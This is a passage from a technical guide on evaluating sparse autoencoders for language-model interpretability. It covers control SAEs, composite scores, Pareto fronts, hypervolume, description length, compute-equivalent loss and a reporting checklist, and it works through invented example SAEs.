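A different control leaves the SAE intact and randomises the language model. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained ordinary TopK SAEs on Pythia, a family of open models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. (Transformers are the type of network behind most language models.) They compared the finished models with three random versions:

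- one with every weight replaced by noise of the same mean and variance;
- one with the same noise but with the trained token embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens at the input, left in place;
- one with the original weights from before training.

The experiment also included a noise control, in which a trained model received a new random vector each time a token appeared, so no token had a consistent representation.

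For the autointerp score, a judge saw texts with some tokens marked and used a latent's description to decide whether the right tokens were marked. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the noise control scored close to chance. The random versions of smaller models scored relatively lower.

Latents from random models were easy to describe because they tended to fire on only one or a few tokens. Heap and colleagues measured this with token entropy, which is low when a latent's activation is concentrated on a few tokens. Token entropy rose in the later layers of trained models, as expected if those layers represent more abstract concepts, but stayed lower in random models.

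These SAEs may have been describing the random models correctly. A random network's activations still carry information about the input token, so a latent for that token accurately describes what the network represents. The researchers' result shows that a high average autointerp score is not evidence of learned concepts, but they do not claim that SAEs find nothing more in trained models.

Combining measures could help here. Autointerp separates the trained model from the noise control but not from the random versions. Token entropy separates it from the random versions, at least in later layers, but is also high for the noise control. A score that requires both to be high could therefore reject all of these controls. Loss recovered cannot contribute, because a random model's loss is poor with or without the SAE, so the formula has no useful denominator.

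Measures that use labelled concepts seem to do better. Karvonen and colleagues ran the SAEBench evaluations on SAEs for a random and a trained version of Pythia-1B. The SAEs for the trained version scored significantly higher on most measures, but not on TPP. The researchers urge caution because most of their measures are meant for comparing SAEs on the same model. For TPP, the probes on the random model start from a much lower accuracy, so the drops in accuracy are hard to compare.

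This evidence addresses the concern raised by Heap and colleagues better than the one raised by Korznikov and colleagues. A random language model has not learned concepts such as professions, so a test for them should give a low score however good the SAE is. The frozen SAEs received activations from a trained model that does represent such concepts. Ranking SAEs on one model requires a score that detects the damaged SAE, and a score that is low for random models may not detect it.

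### Monosemanticity scores on untrained SAEs

An SAE with no information about a concept has a calculated feature monosemanticity score (FMS), the metric from Härle and colleagues, of 0.25. Klotz and colleagues ran a control experiment on vision models, comparing trained SAEs with an untrained TopK SAE and with random activations. They used bird photographs (the CUB dataset) and everyday scenes (COCO).

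| Measure | What it tests | Separates trained from untrained? |
|---|---|---|
| FMS | how well single latents capture a labelled concept | on COCO but not on CUB |
| MonoSemanticity score (MS) | how similar the images that activate a latent are | hardly |
| CKNNA | whether images that are close together in the model stay close in the SAE | no, the untrained SAE scores higher |
| Matching score | how well latents agree with human labels | yes |
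| TAPAScore | whether the matched latents respond when one attribute of an image changes | yes, the untrained SAE falls to almost zero |

For TAPAScore, the researchers made pairs of images that differ in one attribute, such as a bird with a plain or a spotted breast. They then checked whether changing the attribute switched on the latents matched to the new one and switched off the latents matched to the old one. An untrained latent may match a label by chance, but there is no reason to expect it to respond correctly when the attribute changes.

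The comparison favours the researchers' own measures in one respect. FMS and MS grade individual latents, and Klotz and colleagues acknowledge that they were not originally meant to be averaged over a whole SAE. Someone building a composite score would still be likely to use the averages. If the composite gave CKNNA a positive weight, leaving the SAE untrained would raise that part of the score.

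### A battery of control SAEs

These failures suggest six control SAEs on which to test a composite score before using it.

| Control SAE | How to make it | Result a sound score should give |
|---|---|---|
| Random | train it with the encoder or decoder frozen at random values | lower than the fully trained SAE by more than the smallest reliable difference |
| Untrained | leave every weight at its random starting value | close to the lowest score, and a possible zero point |
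| Very sparse | train one SAE with an L0 of 1 and another with an L0 of 0.1 | lower than ordinary SAEs, with no reward as L0 approaches zero |
| Dense | use the principal components of the activations as latents | lower than ordinary SAEs, despite perfect reconstruction |
| Mostly dead | switch off 90% of the latents in a trained SAE | lower than the same SAE when intact |
| Shuffled decoder | exchange the directions among the latents of a trained SAE | far lower than the same SAE when intact |

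Principal components are the perpendicular directions along which activations vary most. Karvonen and colleagues include them as a baseline in their charts. With all 2,304 components of Gemma-2-2B, reconstruction is perfect and L0 is about 2,304. Q is correctly low for this baseline, since it cannot exceed 1/2,304, or about 0.0004. But Q fails badly on the very sparse SAEs, so a score needs tests at both extremes.

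Shuffling the decoder directions among the latents tests whether a score depends on those directions. The reconstruction fails, but every activation stays the same, so L0, autointerp, sparse probing, FMS and CE-Bench would not change. Shuffling would affect only the Steering component of SAEScientist-Bench. Even if that component fell to zero, the expert latents would average 66.3 overall, slightly more than the best agent scored with an intact decoder.

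Autointerp cannot detect a shuffled decoder, but a composite score that also includes loss recovered can, if loss recovered has enough effective weight. It helps to record each component as well as the total, because the separate results show which component to repair or drop if the total fails. Korznikov and colleagues similarly recommend reading the gap to their baselines for each metric instead of giving one verdict, and using several seeds where possible.

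Half of the tests need no training. A researcher can make the untrained, mostly dead, and shuffled SAEs in moments and then only has to evaluate them. Principal components need a single fit to stored activations. The frozen baselines take the longest, about 12 hours each on one GPU in the study by Korznikov and colleagues, so it makes sense to run them only after the score has passed the quicker tests.

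All six controls are bad SAEs, so a researcher cannot use them to detect a score that ranks a perfect SAE too low, as SCR did with Chanin's oracle. On artificial data with known features, the researcher can add a perfect SAE as a seventh control and check that the score ranks it first.

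## Choose what to report beside or instead of one score

Besides computing a composite score, a researcher can choose between SAEs by plotting the components as curves, setting limits on some of them, or converting them into a unit that people already understand. Each option requires a different judgement. The four invented SAEs below let readers compare these options.

| SAE | Design | L0 | Loss recovered | Autointerp |
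|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | 1 | 40 | 0.95 | 0.84 |
| F | 1 | 160 | 0.97 | 0.79 |
| G | 2 | 40 | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| H | 2 | 160 | 0.98 | 0.78 |

All four have 16,384 latents and come from the same layer of the invented model used earlier. That model's prediction loss is 2.5 when untouched and 12.5 under zero ablation.

### Curves at matched sparsity

Most SAE measures change with L0, so comparing two designs fairly requires SAEs with the same L0. Karvonen and colleagues advise researchers who propose a new design to train several SAEs with L0 between 20 and 200, alongside directly comparable baselines. With only one SAE per design, an apparent improvement could come from noise or from a difference in sparsity.

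TopK SAEs let the researcher set L0 directly, but a sparsity penalty only brings L0 close to a target. To compare SAEs at the same L0, the researcher then has to estimate the metric's value there from the SAEs on either side. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* does this with straight lines between neighbouring points on a log-log plot.

In the invented set, E recovers more of the loss than G at an L0 of 40, and H recovers more than F at 160. Interpolating to an L0 of 80 gives an unrecovered share of 0.039 for design 1 and 0.040 for design 2, and the curves cross at about 84. On this measure, design 1 is better for someone who wants a very sparse SAE, and design 2 is better for someone who can accept more active latents. Averaging the share of loss recovered over the two sparsities would give 0.96 for design 1 and 0.95 for design 2 and hide the crossing.

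The ranking of real designs on loss recovered also depends on L0. Below an L0 of 100, Karvonen and colleagues found a clear order: BatchTopK, TopK, JumpReLU, Gated, Matryoshka, P-Annealing, ReLU. Between 100 and 500, all but P-Annealing and ReLU were nearly equal.

Matryoshka came fifth of seven on that curve, so a researcher who looked only at the curve would have little reason to choose it. But at L0 values from 40 to 200, it led on absorption, RAVEL, sparse probing, SCR and TPP. Above 200, it often lost that lead. Its absorption also worsened only slightly as the dictionary grew, while absorption in the other designs got clearly worse.

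Given Chanin's audit, the leads on SCR and TPP are weak evidence, and the SCR lead did not appear on the smaller model, Pythia-160M. The absorption and RAVEL results are still a good reason not to use reconstruction at a given L0 as a proxy for everything else.

Researchers also have to decide what else to hold equal when comparing SAEs. *Efficient Dictionary Learning with Switch Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) describes a design that divides the SAE into smaller ones, called experts, and sends each input to one of them. With equal training compute, this design beats TopK on reconstruction error and loss recovered at a given sparsity. But adding experts makes it use parameters less efficiently, perhaps because several experts have to learn the same latent. The design therefore compares better with TopK when compute is scarce than when memory is scarce.

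Measuring a curve takes longer than measuring a single point. On one GPU, the eight SAEBench evaluations take about 110 minutes for an SAE with 16,000 latents, so evaluating one design at six sparsities takes about 11 hours. The setup shared by all SAEs takes another two and a half hours.

### Pareto fronts and hypervolume

One SAE dominates another if it is better on at least one component and worse on none. The Pareto front is the set of SAEs that no other SAE dominates. To find it, a researcher only needs to know whether higher or lower values are better for each component. The components don't need weights or a common unit.

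E dominates G and H dominates F on L0 and loss recovered, so the Pareto front consists of E and H. G has a higher autointerp score than E, and F has a higher one than H, so adding autointerp puts all four on the front and the method can't rank them.

*Dominance Move* (Li and Yao, 2017) notes that candidates become harder to compare as the number of objectives grows. If the components were independent and never tied, one of two random SAEs would dominate the other half the time with two components, a quarter of the time with three, and less than 1% of the time with eight. Real components are correlated, which changes these figures.

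Noise can also put an SAE on the front. F is there only because its autointerp score is 0.01 higher than H's, which is less than the smallest reliable difference for autointerp, 0.016. If the researcher treats the two scores as tied, H dominates F.

Researchers in optimisation often summarise a front by its hypervolume, which is the size of the region between a set of points and a reference point that is worse than all of them. With two components, this is an area. It scores a set of SAEs, so here it compares the two designs. If the reference point has an L0 of 200 and a loss recovered of 0.90, the hypervolume of design 1 is

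(160 − 40) × (0.95 − 0.90) + (200 − 160) × (0.97 − 0.90) = 8.8

The first term covers L0 values from 40 to 160, where E is the best SAE available, and the second covers values from 160 to 200, where F is the best.

| Reference point (L0, loss recovered) | L0 axis | Design 1 | Design 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200, 0.90 | ordinary | 8.8 | 5.6 |
| 1,000, 0.90 | ordinary | 64.8 | 69.6 |
| 1,000, 0.90 | logarithmic (base 2) | 0.285 | 0.252 |

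Design 1 scores higher when the reference L0 is 200, the top of the range that Karvonen and colleagues recommend, but Design 2 scores higher when it is 1,000, the top of the range they trained. Li and Yao give a similar example, in which one set scores 44 against another's 40, then 48 against 49 after the reference point moves. *Differentiable Expected Hypervolume Improvement for Parallel Multi-Objective Bayesian Optimization* (2020) explains that a distant reference point favours extreme points, such as H, which has high loss recovered.

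Hypervolume has one advantage over a weighted sum, which is that rescaling the components' ranges doesn't change the ranking. *Python Tool for Visualizing Variability of Pareto Fronts over Multiple Runs* (2023) points out that such rescaling multiplies every hypervolume by the same constant. This holds only if the rescaling is linear and the reference point is rescaled too. Putting L0 on a logarithmic axis is a nonlinear change, and it makes design 1 win again.

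Researchers often place the reference point slightly beyond the worst values on the front. *On Scalability of Multi-Objective Evolutionary Algorithms on Combinatorial Optimisation Problems* (2026) uses a margin of one tenth of the front's range. For the front of E and H, this margin puts the reference point at an L0 of 172 and a loss recovered of 0.947. G then contributes nothing, because its loss recovered is below 0.947. This convention also makes the reference point depend on the candidates, as the limits in min-max normalisation do.

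Li and Yao propose a measure that doesn't need a reference point. It is the smallest total distance that the points in one set must move for that set to match or beat every point in the other. However, this distance adds changes in L0 to changes in loss recovered, so it needs a common unit, like any other such sum.

### Limits first, then rank

Another option is to require a minimum on some components and rank the SAEs that meet it by one other component. This suits users who know what they cannot accept but not how much of one component they would trade for another.

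Suppose a researcher sets a minimum for loss recovered and ranks by autointerp. A minimum of 0.92 selects G, 0.95 selects E, 0.97 selects F and 0.98 selects H. The method can therefore select F, which no weighted sum with positive weights can put first. (A mix of one third E and two thirds H would have the same loss recovered as F, a higher autointerp score and a lower L0, so E or H always has a higher sum than F.)

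SAEBench's unlearning score uses a limit of this kind. For each SAE, Karvonen and colleagues try 16 settings, which combine two thresholds for choosing latents, two numbers of latents and four strengths of suppression. Among the settings that keep accuracy on unrelated questions above the 0.99 limit, they select the one with the lowest accuracy on dangerous biology questions. They use only questions that the unmodified model answers correctly in every order of the answer options, so both accuracies start at 1.

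The limit is easy to interpret because it requires the intervention to lose fewer than one correct answer in a hundred. But the score can jump when a setting barely crosses the limit. Suppose one setting leaves accuracies of 0.991 on unrelated questions and 0.80 on biology, and another leaves 0.989 and 0.40. The second removes three times as much biology knowledge but does not count because it misses the limit. With 200 unrelated questions, one extra wrong answer could decide whether a setting passes. Taking the lowest of up to 16 noisy results also makes the SAE look somewhat better than it is.

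The same jump affects the invented set. With a minimum of 0.95, a rerun that gave E a loss recovered of 0.949 would disqualify it. F would then win, and the autointerp score of the chosen SAE would fall from 0.84 to 0.79. A researcher can guard against this by fixing the minimum before seeing the results, marking SAEs whose loss recovered is within measurement error of it, and reporting which SAE wins at nearby values.

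### Description length in bits

Some researchers avoid weights by converting several quantities into one natural unit. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, treat an SAE as a code for sending activation vectors to someone who already has the decoder. The sender has to state which latents are active and how strongly. For a dictionary of D latents and B bits of precision per activation, the message needs at most about

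description length = L0 × (B + log₂ D) bits per token

The formula combines L0 and width without requiring a choice of weight. At a precision of 7 bits, each active latent takes 21 bits in an SAE with 16,384 latents and 23 bits in one with 65,536. At the same error, the wider SAE therefore has the shorter code only if its L0 is at least 9% lower.

Ayonrinde and colleagues use the formula to argue against extreme sparsity. An SAE for GPT-2 with 25,000 latents and an L0 of 65 needs 1,405 bits per token, while sending the 768 activation values directly needs 5,376. For the opposite extreme, a dictionary with a separate latent for every possible sequence of 128 tokens, they report 13,993 bits. Their formula gives about 2,006, which is 1,999 bits to name the sequence plus 7 for the activation. The published figure is the product of these two numbers instead of their sum. The ordinary SAE still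 has the shortest code, though it loses 7% of the variance, and the sequence dictionary's code is about 1.4 times as long instead of ten.

Leaving out the bits needed to send the decoder is reasonable for ordinary SAEs. For an SAE with 16,384 latents on Gemma-2-2B, sending the decoder at 16 bits per number adds only about 1.2 bits per token when spread over 500 million tokens. But the dictionary with a latent for every sequence would need an impossibly large decoder.

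Ayonrinde and colleagues also fix the largest acceptable error, then choose the SAE with the shortest description length among those that meet it. In the invented set, E and G need 840 bits and F and H need 3,360. If the loss recovered must be at least 0.95, the method selects E. If it must be at least 0.97, F and H tie, because SAEs of equal width and precision differ in description length only if their L0 differs.

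In a test of this idea on SAEs for images of handwritten digits, all with about the same reconstruction error, the SAE with the shortest code had latents that looked like pen strokes. Sparser SAEs had latents that looked like whole digits, and denser ones had latents that looked like small fragments. The result is encouraging, but it comes from one simple dataset, and the method requires training many SAEs to find several with similar error.

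Description length can also penalize needless splitting of latents. Suppose that concepts A and B each occur on 10% of tokens, and an SAE can either give each its own latent or add a third latent that fires in place of those two when both concepts occur. The third latent always lowers L0. Under the exact form of description length, which accounts for how often each latent fires, it raises the length from 0.938 to 0.954 bits per token if the concepts are independent, but lowers it to 0.598 bits if they occur together on 9% of tokens.

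The shorter code is not always easier to understand, though. Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello (2026), in *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs*, argue that a code can be short and accurate because its latents mix concepts. If two concepts nearly always occur together, one latent for their combined direction reconstructs both, so one latent is active instead of two. They prove that limiting mixing more strictly never reduces the L0 required for a given error, though for some data it leaves that L0 unchanged. Their estimates of how much L0 increases rely on simplifying assumptions, such as perpendicular concept directions.

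Ayonrinde and colleagues partly anticipate this, since they also require that a person can understand each latent separately, but their formula does not measure whether a person can. Adding autointerp may not fill the gap. Mencattini and colleagues tested common measures against conditions that any measure of mixing should meet. No widely used measure clearly passed, and autointerp did worse than far simpler ones.

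Later work has adopted the compression view more readily than the practice of measuring description length in bits. *Standard SAEs Might Be Incoherent* proposes description length as a way to choose between competing explanations of the same activations. Mencattini and colleagues measure the length of the code by L0, and *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) measures it by the sum of latent activations, a sum that changes if someone rescales the decoder's directions. Karvonen and colleagues explored a description-length evaluation for SAEBench but did not include it among its eight evaluations.

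### Equivalent training compute

*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* measures the performance lost to an SAE in terms of training compute. It runs the language model with the SAE's reconstruction, records the prediction loss, and estimates how much compute a model of the same family would need to reach that loss. With an SAE of 16 million latents in place, GPT-4's loss matched that of a model trained with 10% of its compute. The loss recovered for the same SAE was 98.2% under zero ablation, which sounds far better.

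If prediction loss for the invented set is proportional to compute to the power −0.05, the equivalent share of compute is (2.5 / loss)²⁰.

| SAE | Loss recovered | Prediction loss | Equivalent compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | 0.95 | 3.0 | 2.6% |
| F | 0.97 | 2.8 | 10.4% |
| G | 0.92 | 3.3 | 0.4% |
| H | 0.98 | 2.7 | 21.5% |

The order is the same as for loss recovered, but the ratios are very different. H recovers only 1.07 times as much of the loss as G, yet it has about 55 times the equivalent compute. The result also depends heavily on the assumed curve. With a power of −0.07, H would have 33% and E 7%.

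This conversion needs the losses of smaller models from the same family, which outside researchers often lack. It doesn't measure L0 or whether people can understand the latents. Two models with the same prediction loss can fail in different ways, so a damaged GPT-4 may not behave like a smaller model. Shu and colleagues cite the 10% figure as a reason for concern about SAEs, and add that nobody has adequately measured how reconstruction errors affect the text a model writes. SAEBench still uses loss recovered.

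The same paper tests a way to combine fidelity and describability without choosing a formula. A program writes a description of each latent, and the researcher predicts the latent's activations from the description alone. The decoder turns these predictions into activation vectors, and the researcher measures the language model's prediction loss when these vectors replace the original ones. The loss is low only if the descriptions are accurate and the latents carry the information the model needs. Latents that fire more often automatically count for more.

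This test comes closer to the intended quantity than multiplying loss recovered by the autointerp score does. On GPT-2 small, the descriptions explained more of the model than pairs of neighbouring tokens could. But the program could describe only simple token patterns, and using a language model to write and apply richer descriptions would cost far more.

### Can one number stand for interpretability and steering?

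Combining two measures matters less if they agree. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* compares autointerp with steering on 90 SAEs, with five designs at six sparsities on each of three language models (Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-3B). For each SAE, the researchers scored 1,000 latents with SAEBench's autointerp test, then steered with 100 of them and measured the steering with the AxBench score.

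Kendall's tau between the SAEs' interpretability and steering scores was 0.298, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.159 to 0.419. Tau is the share of pairs that both scores rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. Ignoring ties, the more interpretable of two SAEs was therefore better for steering about 65% of the time.

The agreement was strongest among very sparse SAEs. Tau was 0.54 at an L0 of about 50, 0.35 at 80, 0.18 at 160 and 320, −0.22 at 520 and −0.05 at 820. Each value comes from 15 SAEs, and only the first is statistically significant. The average of the six is 0.17, with an interval from −0.03 to 0.36, so the data are consistent with no relation at matched sparsity. Each group also mixes three language models, and differences between the models could raise or lower the agreement.

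Noise in the two scores may make their agreement look weaker than it is, since the final steering scores use only five instructions per latent. Still, the results don't support using autointerp in place of a steering test.

The researchers also selected the latents that most changed the model's confidence in its next token. They report that the relation between interpretability and steering then disappeared (a tau of −0.069), but they calculated this tau from the percentage gain in steering, not from the steering score after selection. The percentage gain is divided by the score before selection, so an SAE that already steered well may show a small gain and still steer best.

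A user who needs both qualities can still combine the two scores, but should state how large a gain in one would make up for a given loss in the other.

### When a composite score is defensible

The alternatives differ mainly in what the researcher has to assume and how much extra work they need.

| Option | What it assumes | What it costs | Result for the invented set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curves | the right quantity to match | several SAEs per design | design 1 recovers more loss below an L0 of about 84, design 2 above it |
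| Pareto front | only the better direction of each component | no extra measurements | all four unranked on three components |
| Hypervolume | a reference point and a scale for each axis | several SAEs per design | either design can win |
| Limits, then rank | a lowest acceptable value | no extra measurements | any of the four can win |
| Description length | an acceptable error and a precision | many SAEs with similar error | E at a minimum loss recovered of 0.95 |
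| Equivalent compute | a curve of loss against compute | losses of smaller models | H first, G last |

A composite score is defensible when it is used for a stated decision, its users agree on how much of one component to trade for another, each component passes the control tests relevant to what it measures, and the ranking stays the same under other reasonable formulas. Q, which multiplies loss recovered by autointerp and divides by L0, fails the last condition badly. It ranks the four SAEs G, E, F, H, but replacing loss recovered with equivalent compute swaps first and last place, giving H, E, F, G.

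A user who doesn't mind a high L0 could use a simpler score, autointerp + w × loss recovered, where w is the exchange rate between the two. G comes first if w is below 1.33, E if it is between 1.33 and 2, and H if it is above 2. With one run per SAE, the noise in autointerp alone makes G's lead unreliable when w is above 0.8 and H's when w is below 2.6. E's lead is unreliable at every w.

Suppose a team wants to trace a model's computation through an SAE. Before seeing the results, the team agrees that 0.01 of loss recovered is worth 0.03 of autointerp, so w is 3. H then leads F by 0.02. H also comes first under a weighted product and, narrowly, under a weighted harmonic mean. If the components pass their control tests, the team has good reason to choose H. A team that mainly wants clear descriptions of latents should ignore this score, because it ranks G last.

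### Reporting checklist

Anyone who publishes a composite score for SAEs should report:

- the decision that the score is meant to support, and the users who agreed on the exchange rates;
- every component separately, with its unit, its better direction and the meaning of zero, including the ablation method or the score from guessing;
- the width, L0 and share of dead latents of every SAE, with curves over several L0 values when comparing designs;
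- what the comparison holds equal, such as L0, width, training data or compute;
- the full formula, including any rescaling and the order in which it averages over texts, concepts and components;
- the exchange rates at typical values and the effective weight of each component among the SAEs compared;
- the data used to fit any weights, and the agreement on SAEs that played no part in the fit;
- the number of evaluation and training seeds, and the smallest reliable difference in the final score;
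- the results of control SAEs, for each component as well as the total;
- the ranking under at least two other reasonable formulas, with a list of the pairs that change order;
- any reference point, limit, error tolerance or compute curve, with the results for nearby choices;
- the SAEs that the evidence cannot separate, reported as tied.
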